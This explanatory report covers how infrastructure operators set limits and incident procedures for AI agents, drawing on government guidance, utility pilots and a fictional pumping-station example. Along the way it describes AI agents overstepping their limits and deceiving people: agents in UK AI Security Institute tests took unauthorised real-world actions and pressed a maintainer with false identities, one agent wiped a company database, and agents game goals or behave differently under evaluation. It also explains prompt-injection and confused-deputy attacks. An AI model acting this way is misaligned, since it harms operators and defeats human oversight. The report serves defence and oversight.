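# How Organisations Learn to Secure AI Agents in Critical Infrastructure

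## AI agents, critical infrastructure and the missing security procedures

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model, usually a large language model (LLM) like those behind ChatGPT, to plan steps and carry them out through tools such as databases, email or control software. Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would seriously harm public safety, health or the economy, such as power, water, hospitals, finance and communications. Operators, the organisations that own or run those systems, have begun to deploy agents. Agents already support "mission-critical capabilities" in these sectors, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that the Australian government's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) published in May 2026 with five partner agencies, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

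Procedures for handling an agent that goes wrong have not kept pace with deployment. Robert Saul, who heads the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, wrote in the programme for a May workshop, issued by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026), that organisations deploy AI systems faster than they update their incident response plans. This is one practitioner's impression, and his employer sells AI services, but NIST's own report on the workshop, which drew more than 400 participants, is consistent with it. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* quotes the report as saying that response procedures designed for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when the software is AI.

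### What an agent consists of

An AI agent combines a model with tools that connect it to other software, a memory of earlier steps, outside data sources, permissions that fix what its account may read or change, and triggers that start it. A person supplies the goal, and ASD's ACSC gives the example "minimise downtime for this server". An alarm from the monitoring software might trigger such an agent. The model would read the alarm, the server's recent logs and any record of the last outage in memory, then select an action, such as restarting a service. If the permissions allowed it, a tool would restart the service and return the result to the model, which would select the next action. This loop would repeat until the server ran normally or the agent reached a limit. Some agents can also create further agents and give them parts of the job.

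An AI agent takes actions itself, whereas a chatbot, which may contain the same model, produces text for a person who decides what to do about it. An agent can therefore cause damage that nobody intended while pursuing the goal it was given. For example, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might switch off security updates because they require reboots. Researchers call this specification gaming.

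Industrial controllers in power stations and waterworks have opened valves and tripped breakers without human action for decades. They often run programs in "ladder logic", a notation that ties each output to a condition (if the tank passes this level, close the inlet). An engineer can read every rule in such a program, and the same inputs produce the same output each time. An LLM has no such readable set of rules. CISA and ASD's ACSC note in their December 2025 joint guidance on AI in industrial systems that LLM engineers usually build in some randomness, so identical inputs can produce different responses. An agent also chooses its own steps towards a goal, which is why organisations buy one. For both reasons, passing a test is weaker evidence of later behaviour for an agent than for a ladder-logic program.

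Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in text an AI agent reads. An LLM receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text, and cannot reliably tell them apart. An attacker without a password or direct access to the agent can therefore put instructions in a phishing email, and an agent that monitors the inbox may follow them and download malware.

Least privilege is a much older rule that gives a user or program only the access its task requires. To illustrate the risk of breaking this rule, ASD's ACSC and its partners describe an agent that installs security patches and has broad write access to the file system. An employee from outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent applies the patch and deletes the logs because its permissions allow both. If it had write access only to the software being patched,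 it could not have deleted the logs.

The rule is harder to apply to agents than to ordinary programs, because engineers can list in advance what an ordinary program will do. Permissions are also coarse. *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, argues that an account may have the right to use a tool while the task does not authorise every use of it. A purchasing agent's task may allow it to compare offers but not to place an order.

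### IT, OT and the Purdue model

Infrastructure operators run two kinds of computer system. Information technology (IT) handles information, including email, billing, patient records and payments. Operational technology (OT) monitors and controls physical equipment. NIST's definition of OT includes industrial control systems as well as building management, fire control and door-locking mechanisms. A water utility depends on OT for its basic service. A bank has relatively little OT, while a hospital has a lot of both IT and OT.

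Engineers commonly use the Purdue model to describe how the two fit together. It arranges an operator's devices and networks in levels, from the machinery at the bottom to the business offices at the top. The table follows the version of the model in the December 2025 guidance and includes one AI use from the guidance for each level.

| Level | What sits there | One use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, and actuators such as valves and motors | Readings from the devices serve as training data for predictive models |
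| 1: local controllers | Small industrial computers that regulate one process, such as programmable logic controllers | A lightweight model inside the controller flags anomalies |
| 2: local supervision | Control systems and screens through which staff oversee one process or line | A model detects early signs of equipment trouble and alerts staff |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Systems for the whole site, including "historians", databases of past readings | A model predicts when equipment will need maintenance |
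| 4 and 5: business networks | Office and corporate IT | LLMs and agents improve workflows between business staff and engineers |

The AI at levels 0 to 3 is mostly older, narrower predictive models that learn from sensor data and output a number or a warning. CISA and ASD's ACSC place LLMs typically at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data that the operator has exported from the plant. So the typical agent in a utility today runs in the office, away from the pumps, although one that writes maintenance orders already influences the plant floor. This separation reflects current practice and could change. In October 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told owners of defence-related OT that organisations are increasingly integrating AI into OT, ExecutiveGov reported.

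Security usually means protecting three properties: confidentiality (outsiders cannot read the data), integrity (nobody can improperly alter it) and availability (the system works when people need it). In an office, a breach of confidentiality is often the worst case. In operational technology (OT), the order tends to reverse because the equipment can hurt people. A stolen pressure reading matters less than a pump that stops or a dam gate that opens at the wrong time. NIST therefore has a separate manual for OT, the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), which explains how to secure these systems while meeting their particular performance, reliability and safety requirements. Confidentiality still matters, because network diagrams and engineering drawings remain useful to attackers for years, and an operator that gives them to an AI agent has another copy to protect.

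The same priorities make OT slow to patch. A controller in a treatment plant runs around the clock, so IT staff can't update it and reboot it overnight as they would an office laptop. The update has to wait for a planned shutdown, and before that someone has to check that the new version still meets the plant's timing and safety requirements and that the vendor still certifies the configuration. Much of the equipment is also old and lacks the computing power and standard data formats that newer software needs. As a result, the machinery an agent connects to stays the same for years, along with any weaknesses it has, while the agent and the services it relies on may change every few weeks.

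### Whose agent was it?

News reports in 2026 have used phrases like "AI agent incident" for three quite different things.

An operator's own agent may misbehave. The operator chose the agent, granted its permissions and can revoke them. Some of the evidence will be in the operator's logs, but the vendor (the company that sold the agent or a product containing one) may hold the rest.

Attackers also use AI agents, and their victims can include organisations that have not deployed any AI. In an alert of 30 November 2026, reported by MeriTalk, CISA said it had responded to numerous break-ins at US government bodies and infrastructure organisations in which attackers used agents. The agency gave no count and described the attackers' methods as familiar ones carried out at greater speed and scale.

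The most publicised events of the year involved developers, the companies that train AI models. During training or testing, some of their agents left the exercise and reached other organisations' systems. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute in July, agents took unauthorised actions in the real world in 10 of 122 runs. One tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press the project's maintainer, who refused. The institute found no resulting harm. It had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards for the tests, so the results do not show how often commercial products fail. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga writes that four developers disclosed roughly 30 such incidents between July and October. About half reached an outside party, including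 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the Medicare portal of Services Australia. His own tally is above 80.

Who can respond to the event depends on whose agent is involved. An operator can shut down its own agent within minutes if it has prepared to do so. It cannot shut down an attacker's agent, so it must block the intrusion as it would any other. With a developer's stray agent, the operator depends on the developer to notice the problem and phone the operator.

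Prompt injection falls into more than one category, because an outsider's text makes the operator's own agent do the harm. In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA addressed the distinction in ten voluntary practices, written mainly for organisations that train and evaluate agents. The agencies use the term "control incident" only for significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the agent's limits. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that they count an action that stems from prompt injection as instructed, with the attacker as the instructor, so it falls outside the term. This distinction helps an investigator looking for causes, but it is less useful to a utility whose agent has just paid the wrong supplier, because the utility has to stop the agent either way.

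### Why US documents say "super intelligence"

The title of those October practices refers to "Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation", which readers may mistake for a reference to superhuman AI. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, that directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The order gives the new term the existing legal definition of the old one, according to the full text in the Hindustan Times. An "SI agent" in a CISA or NIST document is therefore an ordinary AI agent.

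The White House said it chose the name to convey what today's systems can do, according to a fact sheet quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The Hindustan Times saw the change as an attempt to improve the technology's poor public image. Agencies do not have to revise older documents, so the guidance of December 2025 and May 2026 still uses "AI". The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new statutory definition, and if Congress adopts one, the two terms may no longer mean the same thing.

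### What a playbook has to settle

A security playbook is a written, rehearsed procedure for deploying a system safely or responding when it fails. For example, organisations can prepare one for ransomware, malicious software that locks an organisation's files until it pays. A good ransomware playbook states who may disconnect infected machines at any hour, where the clean backups are, and in what order to restore systems. It also lists contacts for the regulator, police, insurer and customers. Writing and practising the playbook lets staff settle disagreements before an emergency.

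An equivalent for agents would have to answer similar questions:

- Who may stop the agent, and does that person need anyone's approval?
- What does stopping it involve? Disconnecting one computer may achieve little if the agent can still act through other services, as participants at the NIST workshop warned, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. The operator may have to revoke the agent's credentials as well.
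- Who does the agent's work in the meantime?
- What do the logs record, who holds them and for how long?
- Whom does the operator tell, inside and outside the organisation, and how soon?
- Who decides that the agent may start again?

Stopping is the hardest of these in a plant, where availability comes first. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, fears that an organisation unable to see how far an AI incident extends will suspend far more than it needs to. Such a suspension is expensive in an office, and in a water system it could do more harm than the original fault. In his slides for the NIST workshop, Saul (2026) asks organisations to work out in advance what they can isolate without disrupting production, and what the consequences of doing nothing would be. He also asks them to list every account and key the agent uses, trace where its data comes from and goes, and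 describe what its failures look like.

Some written guidance on AI incidents exists, but operators lack a procedure that has been through real failures in plants and offices like theirs. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework* (2026), an industry document, contains sample playbooks, including one for detecting prompt injection. NIST plans to revise its general incident response guide. *AI Incident Management*, its slides for the May workshop, separates attacks on AI from misuse and malfunction, which may involve no attacker. The road map that followed sets no deadlines. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in a NIST report on monitoring AI systems after deployment, call the field's best practices, validated methods and common vocabulary nascent.

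Operators of critical infrastructure can acquire security procedures for AI agents only through a process of learning, which runs roughly as follows. An operator deploys an agent and limits what it can reach, relying at first largely on guesswork and general advice. It then observes the agent at work. When something goes wrong, or nearly does, staff investigate using the agent trace, the time-ordered record of what the agent read, decided, stored and did. The operator reports the event to the authorities if the law requires it, and shares the lesson with others in its sector so that they can avoid the same failure. Standards bodies, regulators and vendors turn recurring lessons into guidance, rules and product settings, which help the next operator set its limits with less guesswork. A failure early in this process weakens the later steps, because an operator that kept no trace has little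 to investigate and nothing reliable to share.

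## How agents enter infrastructure before rules for them exist

Outsiders, including regulators, often cannot tell which operators have deployed AI agents. In September 2026 the New York State Public Service Commission ordered the utilities it regulates to report on their use of AI twice a year, with the first reports due within 60 days. Officials called it one of the first efforts of its kind in the country, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026). A month later Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, and the state's consumer counsel asked their own utility regulator for a similar review. Tong's office knew that Connecticut utilities used AI but said the extent was not public, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026). The petition asks for details of each system, including how much human oversight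 it has, and for information on outside vendors.

A list of every "AI system" at a utility would include many systems that are neither new nor agents. New York's utilities use AI to inspect facilities, model outages and serve customers. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* reports that grid operators use it to monitor transmission lines and isolate faults. Some of these narrower systems act without human approval. One that RAND studied automatically adjusts the heating and cooling of commercial buildings to save energy. The New York commission wants to know whether each system uses machine learning or generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. The answer helps identify agents, but generative AI also includes chatbots.

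### What operators have deployed

Several electricity companies and their suppliers have described systems in enough detail to show what the AI reads and who acts on its output. Hospitals and banks keep different records under different rules, and may give agents quite different access.

Companies that want to take a power line or generator out of service for maintenance need approval from the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's high-voltage grid. Staff look up operating procedures and similar past outages, then calculate the effect on the rest of the grid. Latitude Media reports that they handle hundreds of outages a day. In 2025 CAISO began testing Genie, a set of LLM agents from Open Access Technology International (OATI), which already supplied much of CAISO's software. One agent picks out keywords in the free-text notes on a request and flags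 possible discrepancies. Others search for similar past outages or compile nightly reports. Staff can also ask Genie in a chat window which requests might limit a particular transmission path the next day. The software first retrieves relevant documents, and the model then answers from them with references. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, reduces the risk of invented answers.

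Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan write in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, CAISO's own account of the pilot, that Genie's suggestions will remain advisory and operators will keep the final decision. Genie can read maintenance requests, procedures and public price data, but a person approves the outage. In July 2025 operators were testing four agents one at a time, and OATI hoped to have Genie inside CAISO's outage software by December. Both accounts date from the pilot and contain no results. DISTRIBUTECH's *Here, at last*, a 2026 conference abstract, presents the project as a breakthrough after years in which utilities mostly bought customer chatbots and forecasting tools, but it was written to advertise a talk and is weak evidence of performance.

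An advisory agent can't switch off a line, but it can contribute to a bad decision by leaving out information. Abhimanyu Thakur, a vice president at OATI, told Latitude Media that for 200 outages Genie might pick out the three most important documents and the key paragraphs in them. An operator who reads only those paragraphs saves a lot of time but misses anything Genie wrongly left out. In July 2025 CAISO was still working out how to measure success. The first metric it chose was the time operators spend on reviews, which would also fall if Genie skipped an important document.

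Duke Energy, a large US utility, uses agents from Amazon Web Services (AWS) in interconnection studies, which show whether the grid can take a new power plant or a large new customer. The agents prepare data and run parts of each study in the simulation software that Duke's engineers already use, according to T&D World's *AWS, Duke Energy Use AI Agents to Accelerate Interconnection Studies*. They use grid models, scripts and engineering standards to produce a study, so they don't operate live equipment. Engineers direct the work and make the final engineering decisions.

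AWS, which sells the service, says the agents cut data preparation from about two weeks to hours. That figure doesn't measure accuracy. Simulation software, rather than an LLM, calculates the power flows, which removes one source of error. But if an agent prepares the wrong data, the simulator's results won't describe the real grid, and an engineer would have to notice the error.

In nuclear power, AI has spread quickly but mostly as a way to search documents. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which runs the Diablo Canyon plant in California, announced a deal with the startup Atomic Canyon in late 2024. The Markup (2025) reported that Atomic Canyon's tool was "for now" meant only to help workers navigate technical documents. By August 2026, after a six-month pilot, the startup was offering plants across North America another product, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA). Slashdot's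 *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes an IEEE Spectrum report that nearly all 94 US reactors had received an offer to integrate AI into their operations this year, and that most had accepted.

NIVA uses industry records, including reports of past events at other plants, to answer questions, and it cites its sources. It takes no actions, so it is an assistant and not an agent. Atomic Canyon (2026) announced plans to pilot a troubleshooting module later that year, which would guide staff through technical questions and may bring NIVA closer to the machinery.

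Equipment AI, a competitor's product, already works with live plant data. It combines sensor readings with operator logs, work orders, procedures and design documents to help engineers diagnose alarms as they occur. Its maker, Nuclearn (2026), says it is in use at several nuclear plants but does not name them. Some of the readings come from the plant historian, which sits at level 3 of the Purdue model, below the business networks where LLMs usually run. Information flows up from the plant to the AI, and an engineer decides what to do about the alarm.

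Other projects are not yet part of operators' daily work. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre, is testing AI tools from AWS in a control-room test facility, according to AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*. POWER Magazine's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* reports that in July 2026 the US Department of Energy announced an award to the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, for a "Scalable Agentic Grid Engine". The engine is meant for the local networks that deliver power to customers.

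Going by these descriptions, none of the systems at CAISO, Duke or the nuclear plants operates equipment. That can still be consistent with the reference to "mission-critical capabilities" in the May 2026 guidance from Australia and its partners, because an outage review is critical to running a grid even if a person signs it.

### Four routes past the existing checks

Operators already have checks that could stop an unsafe agent. Procurement staff review a product before the organisation buys it. Under change control, someone must approve a system change before it goes live, and safety reviewers assess whether a change to equipment or procedures could hurt people. But each check begins with an event, such as a purchase order or a change request, and agents can enter without one.

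An agent can arrive through a product the operator already owns. CAISO got Genie from an existing supplier, which made it easier to fit into the software its staff were already using. CAISO treated Genie as a new system and says that any AI capability will need testing, review and executive approval. Another operator might receive a similar agent as one feature of a routine update. The procurement review wouldn't cover it, because that took place when the operator first bought the product. Staff would probably catch it during change control if they install updates themselves and read the release notes. They could easily miss an agent that runs on the vendor's computers, as Genie does in OATI's data centres, because the vendor can alter it without installing anything at the operator. A contract can require the vendor to give notice. Plants are better protected than offices, because OT updates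 are slow and deliberate, whereas a lot of office software updates itself.

An agent may enter infrastructure through a department's pilot, when a planning or maintenance team tries one on a small budget, sometimes with old data. Procurement may give a cheap trial only a light review, and a safety review may not apply to a tool that touches no equipment. The greater risk comes later, when staff begin to rely on the pilot for real work. This requires no new installation, so nobody files a change request. OATI's plan for Genie reduces this risk by adding the agents to the outage software in steps, each of which CAISO can review. Duke and AWS are extending their agents from one kind of study to planning for large new customers. Change control that tracks software versions may miss a new use of the same software, even if a mistake in the new use would do more harm.

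An engineer with a personal AI subscription can connect an agent to a work mailbox in a few minutes. This bypasses procurement, change control and safety review, because the engineer has bought nothing through the company and changed none of its systems. The agent also acts through the engineer's account, so the logs may record its actions as the engineer's. IT staff can look for such agents by listing the outside applications that have access to company accounts, or by monitoring traffic to AI services. These agents also make inventories like New York's less complete, since a utility can only report the agents it knows about.

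**The security team's own AI.** Security staff receive far more alerts than they can read, so they have a good reason to let software sort them. An opinion article in Utility Dive describes, with illustrative numbers, a system that flags 10,000 events a day and an AI tool that passes on 500 of them. Grid-security rules in North America require utilities to document such decisions, and the article argues that most utilities could not explain why the tool dismissed the other 9,500. The tool in this example is a machine learning model that sorts alerts, not an agent. An agent that could also lock accounts or disconnect computers would be riskier, because it might cut off a machine the plant needs. Procurement and change control often rely on the security team to judge new software, but here the team would be judging its own tool. The first independent review might come from an outside auditor,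 months after the agent started work.

### What the surveys measure

In an April 2026 press release, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit that promotes security practices for cloud computing and AI, reported that 82% of organisations had unknown AI agents in their IT systems and that 65% had experienced an agent-related incident in the past 12 months. The figures come from a survey commissioned by Token Security, a security company. According to The Paypers, 418 IT and security professionals answered it online in January 2026.

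The press release also reports data exposure at 61%, operational disruption at 43% and financial losses at 35%. The Paypers makes clear that these are shares of the 65% of organisations that had an incident, so they come to roughly 40%, 28% and 23% of all respondents. These are still high numbers for a technology most organisations had barely started to use a year or two earlier.

The 82% figure is also uncertain, because nobody can count agents they do not know about. Respondents must have been guessing or thinking of agents that were found later. An organisation could be counted in the 82% whether the agent it found had read nothing sensitive or had been copying customer records for months.

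A second survey suggests how much the results depend on the questions and the sample. The same organisation had published it five days earlier for Zenity, a company that sells security and governance software for AI. In it, 47% of respondents reported a security incident involving an agent in the past year, 18 percentage points fewer than in the Token Security survey. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) also reports that 53% of organisations had seen agents exceed their intended permissions. This figure is higher than the share with an incident, so some respondents probably did not count exceeding permissions as an incident, unless the extra cases were more than a year old. An operator that does not count these cases will record fewer incidents than one that does, even if both run the same agents.

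In the third survey, reported in February by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), 84% of respondents doubted they could pass a compliance audit focused on agent behaviour or access controls. Strata Identity, which sells access management software, commissioned it. All three sponsors profit when companies worry about agents. The numbers may still be accurate, but the sponsors have little reason to pay for questions that might produce reassuring answers.

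None of these figures is an estimate for critical infrastructure. The 418 respondents are described by profession and by the size and location of their organisations, but not by industry, so it is unclear whether any worked for a power company or a hospital. Even if some did, IT staff may know little about the tools that contractors and engineers use inside a plant. The surveys do indicate that unapproved agents are common enough in ordinary companies that an operator should look for them before assuming it has none.

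### The case for moving early

Utilities say they are short of skilled people. Chelle Izzi, PG&E's chief commercial officer, told a conference in September 2026 that the company cannot hire transmission planners fast enough, according to Broadband Breakfast's *A California Utility, Its Grid Operator and Google on AI Power Demand* (2026). She was talking about data centres' demand for power and was not selling agents. At the end of 2025 more than 2,000 gigawatts of generation and storage were waiting to connect to the US grid, and projects that began operating that year had typically spent over five years in the connection process. AWS points to the shortage of qualified engineers as a reason to use its agents. Nuclearn's chief executive makes a similar argument about nuclear plants, where experienced engineers are retiring and taking their knowledge with them.

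The shortage of planners is a real reason to use agents, but it also makes their work harder to check. Every deployment described above relies on a qualified person to check what the AI produces. A utility with too few planners also has too few people to notice a bad study, and if agents multiply the number of studies, each one may get less attention. In Duke's view, agents give engineers more time for judgement and review. That holds if the utility uses the saved hours for checking, but a five-year backlog creates strong pressure to use them for the next project instead.

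Speed is another argument for using agents. The Pacific Northwest laboratory and AWS want tools that help control-room staff respond to storms and to cyber or physical attacks, which can unfold faster than staff can follow. CISA's warning about attackers who use agents to work faster strengthens the security case. According to POWER Magazine, Hendrik Hamann, a scientist at Brookhaven National Laboratory, argues that grid operators examine only a handful of the billions of situations that could arise, and that AI could examine far more. But his models learn from voltages and frequencies rather than text, so his argument does not by itself give operators a reason to deploy LLM agents.

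The argument most relevant to playbooks is that operators learn by using agents on small tasks. Thakur explained that OATI tests Genie's agents separately because it does not want to finish a giant system before finding out whether its answers are accurate. Government agencies also advise operators to start with low-risk tasks. An operator that waits avoids early failures but learns nothing from them, and it may later adopt agents in a hurry. The lessons from small tasks are limited, though. A year of good document searches gives staff practice in spotting invented answers, but it reveals little about how an agent would behave with permission to reschedule an outage.

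### The case for waiting

Critics worry most about control systems. Knuckey, writing in the trade publication RTO Insider, warns that utilities risk bringing random behaviour into systems that engineers designed to be predictable. Her example is high-voltage direct current, which carries large amounts of power over long distances and where an error can kill someone. She wants the industry to define reliable AI and build safeguards around it before problems arise. Her objection is strong for agents that operate equipment but much weaker for agents that find documents, and the deployments operators have described so far are closer to document search.

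A lack of records is a problem even for advisory tools. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) quotes an expert who says most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why. This is one person's judgement, but it fits the survey respondents' doubts about audits. Missing records also undermine the argument from experience, because an operator can't learn much from running an agent without a record of what it did.

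RAND's researchers found a risk that no operator could discover by testing only its own system. They ran thousands of simulations of a power grid, giving AI to more and more of its operators, and at some point the performance of the whole grid began to decline. The operators with AI chose from a much wider range of actions, and those without it struggled to interpret and respond to these unexpected moves. The simulations concerned AI used in operational decisions, not agents that do paperwork, and a real grid may react differently. Still, they suggest that a successful pilot at one company is limited evidence of what happens when its neighbours adopt the same technology. Waiting may also carry risks, since the operators who struggled were the ones without AI.

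Tong and Connecticut's consumer counsel, Claire Coleman, take a position between the two camps. Coleman says AI could make utilities more efficient and save customers money, but that this should not come at the expense of safety or reliability. Both want regulators to know which AI systems utilities are running and what safeguards they have. A review of those systems would not stop a utility from deploying a new agent, and its list might be out of date by the time the regulator read it, but it would give the regulator a baseline for the next review.

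Much of the disagreement is about whether small tasks stay small. When Diablo Canyon introduced its search tool, an executive called it a "copilot" and not a "decision-maker", and said that staff spent about 15,000 hours a year looking through records. eWeek reported that Tamara Kneese of the research group Data & Society doubted a nuclear plant would use generative AI for only one kind of task. So far she looks partly right. Nuclear plants across the country have adopted AI tools, and suppliers are moving from document search towards troubleshooting and alarm diagnosis, but people still make the decisions. OATI expects to have hundreds of agents available eventually. Each addition may be reasonable on its own, and each will be easier to approve because the last one caused no trouble. An operator that wants to learn from small tasks without drifting into large ones has to decide in advance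 which new permissions or uses will trigger another review.

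## Setting an agent's first limits from general guidance

An operator has to set limits for its first agent before it knows how that agent fails. Government guidance offers general advice, which the operator must turn into specific permissions and checks. For example, a fictional water company wants an LLM agent to help plan pump maintenance. The agent will read the pumps' sensor history and old work orders (the records of each repair) and draft repair schedules. If that goes well, the company may let it take pumps out of service. The station has three pumps, and two can meet peak demand, so the third is a standby.

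### The two documents an operator would start from

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published jointly with eight partner agencies, sets out four principles for using AI in plants: understand the risks of AI, consider whether AI suits the plant at all, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and safe ways to fail. Its strongest advice, which concerns physical safety, is that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because they may be too unreliable and can invent plausible data. The agencies also want operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, and to keep a way back to conventional automation or manual control.

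ASD's ACSC and its five partners wrote their non-binding May 2026 guidance for agents in IT environments. They sort the risks into five categories: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. Their strongest advice is to "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". CISA's (2026) announcement of the guidance, also non-binding, lists alignment with existing cybersecurity frameworks first among its recommendations, though not everyone agrees that those frameworks are enough for agents.

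The water company needs both, because its agent starts with office work and may later act on the plant. Drafting a schedule is low-risk, since a planner can throw the draft away. It is less clearly "non-sensitive", because CISA warns that pressure and flow readings can reveal how a plant behaves and that a model trained on them may retain them. The company therefore keeps engineering drawings and network diagrams away from the agent, and its contract forbids the vendor from training models on the data.

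Taking a pump out of service could be a safety decision, because low pressure can leave fire hydrants without enough water. The company leaves that decision to the station's existing controller, whose ladder logic releases a pump only if the other two are available and the reservoir is above a fixed level. The agent may propose which pump to release and when, but it can't override the controller.

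Both documents also raise the possibility of not using an agent. CISA asks operators to check whether an established technology would do the job, and ASD's ACSC suggests cutting low-value processes rather than automating them. The company already has a narrow predictive model that flags unusual vibration, which is enough to spot a worn bearing. An LLM can add something only because it can read the technicians' free-text notes, which the older model can't use. If the notes are poor, the company has little reason to buy the agent.

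### Five kinds of risk at one pumping station

The main privilege risk is that the agent has more access than it needs. ASD's ACSC describes a "confused deputy" problem, in which a user with few rights manipulates an agent with broad rights into acting for them. At the water company, a contractor who isn't allowed to close work orders could add a note to one, asking the agent to mark an overdue inspection as complete. The company gives the agent read access to pump records and write access only to a folder of drafts. The agent can't close or delete anything. The drawback is that a planner has to copy every approved draft into the maintenance system by hand.

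That chore would tempt many organisations to grant wider access. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* reports that in May an agent wiped the whole live database, including backups, of PocketOS, which provides software for automotive businesses. The agent had been doing ordinary work when it found that its credentials did not match. The chief executive blamed a blanket permission to run deletion commands without a user's confirmation. This is his account of his own company's failure, but a narrower permission would have prevented the deletion whatever the agent's reason for it.

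Design and configuration risks come from how staff connect the agent. A live connection to the plant's historian would be the simplest set-up, but it would give anyone who took over the agent a route into the plant's network. CISA recommends that the plant push data out instead, without giving the AI system lasting access. The company sends a copy of the readings to the office network once an hour over a one-way link. The agent therefore can't help with a pump that began overheating ten minutes ago, and the station keeps its existing alarms for that. ASD's ACSC also warns against checking permissions only when an agent starts up, because the agent may keep using a permission that someone has since withdrawn. The company's software checks permissions at every request, which adds a short delay and one more component that can fail.

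An agent can cause harm even when its access is correct. An agent told to minimise pump downtime could postpone repairs, since a pump under repair is out of service. So the scheduling software rejects any draft that drops a safety inspection or delays a repair beyond the manufacturer's interval. The company enforces these rules outside the model because LLM agents may bypass their instructions. But experienced planners sometimes have a good reason to delay a repair by a week, for example to share a crane with another job. The agent can't propose that, so planners must handle these cases themselves.

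Structural risks arise when errors spread between connected programs. Suppose the purchasing department has an agent that orders parts based on the maintenance schedule. An error in a draft schedule could cause a wrong order before anyone had read the draft. In a scenario from ASD's ACSC, one agent produces a made-up output and later agents treat it as true. The water company lets other software use only schedules a planner has approved, and it blocks the maintenance agent from creating further agents or adding tools. Parts orders then wait for the planner to approve the schedule, sometimes for days, and the company loses some of the automation it paid for.

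The remaining category is accountability. If a pump fails after the agent has rescheduled its repair, someone will have to work out whether the fault lay with the sensor data, the agent, the planner or the crew. The company gives the agent its own identity in the logs, separate from any employee's, and stores the logs where the agent can't alter them. Each approval includes the approver's name. This takes storage and staff time, because agents produce long, repetitive logs in which the important entries are hard to find. The company also has to design the agent's identity largely by itself. NIST published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for agents in February 2026, according to IT Brew, but has not yet issued standards.

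### From reading to acting in four steps

ASD's ACSC recommends that operators start an agent with little access and independence, then expand or withdraw them as evidence comes in. The agencies let the operator choose the steps and the evidence. The table shows what the water company might choose, and all its numbers are invented.

| Step | What the agent may do | Evidence required to advance | Event that sends the agent back |
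|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read only | Answer planners' questions about the pumps | Three months of use, with at least 95 correct answers to 100 questions that planners had already answered themselves | It reaches data outside its permissions: the company switches it off |
| 2. Draft | Write repair schedules into the drafts folder | Six months with no more serious errors than in planners' own schedules; planners catch at least 11 of 12 planted errors | A draft relies on a reading or work order that does not exist: back to step 1 |
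| 3. Act with approval | Ask for a pump's release, which a person approves and the controller checks | Twelve months and 100 requests, none of which the controller refuses; approvers catch at least 22 of 24 planted errors | The controller refuses a request that a person approved, or part of the agent trace is missing: back to step 2 |
| 4. Act alone within bounds | Release the standby pump only, on weekdays, for up to four hours | There is no further step | It attempts anything outside the bounds, or the controller refuses a request: back to step 3 |

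The planted errors test the people who check the agent. The company adds a false item to the agent's work, such as a repair on a pump that is already dismantled, and records whether the planner notices. The software then discards the item so that nobody carries it out.

In step 1, planners write down their own answers before they see the agent's, because people who see a recommendation first are more likely to agree with it. The company also runs the agent on the previous year's records to check whether it would have identified the pumps that later needed repair. Before step 3, it connects the agent to a spare controller with no pump attached. CISA recommends a similar progression, from simple test systems to realistic equipment, and only then to production. These tests can find faults with little effort, but ASD's ACSC warns that an agent may behave differently while someone is evaluating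 it, so the company also requires months of ordinary work at every step.

A good record of drafting does not show what the agent will do when the controller refuses a request, because the agent has never had one refused. The company could learn some of this by having the agent submit requests to the spare controller while the agent is still at step 2.

Tightening an agent's limits should be much faster than loosening them. ASD's ACSC recommends set rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it does something unexpected. The water company's software withdraws the agent's right to request a pump as soon as one of the listed events occurs, and staff investigate afterwards. Some of these events will be false alarms, and after each one staff will have to plan manually for a few days. That is acceptable for planned maintenance, which can usually wait. *US Agencies Detail Incident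 Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the ten voluntary practices US agencies published in October 2026 also cover recovery after an agent goes wrong.

Rolling back the agent's permissions doesn't undo what it has already done. Staff can return a pump to service with one command until the crew opens it. After that, the pump is unavailable until the crew puts it back together, which may take the rest of the day. ASD's ACSC advises operators to classify actions by how easily they can be reversed, and here that changes during the job. The company therefore requires the crew leader to confirm with the control room before opening a pump, even at step 4, so that a person is still involved before the release becomes hard to undo.

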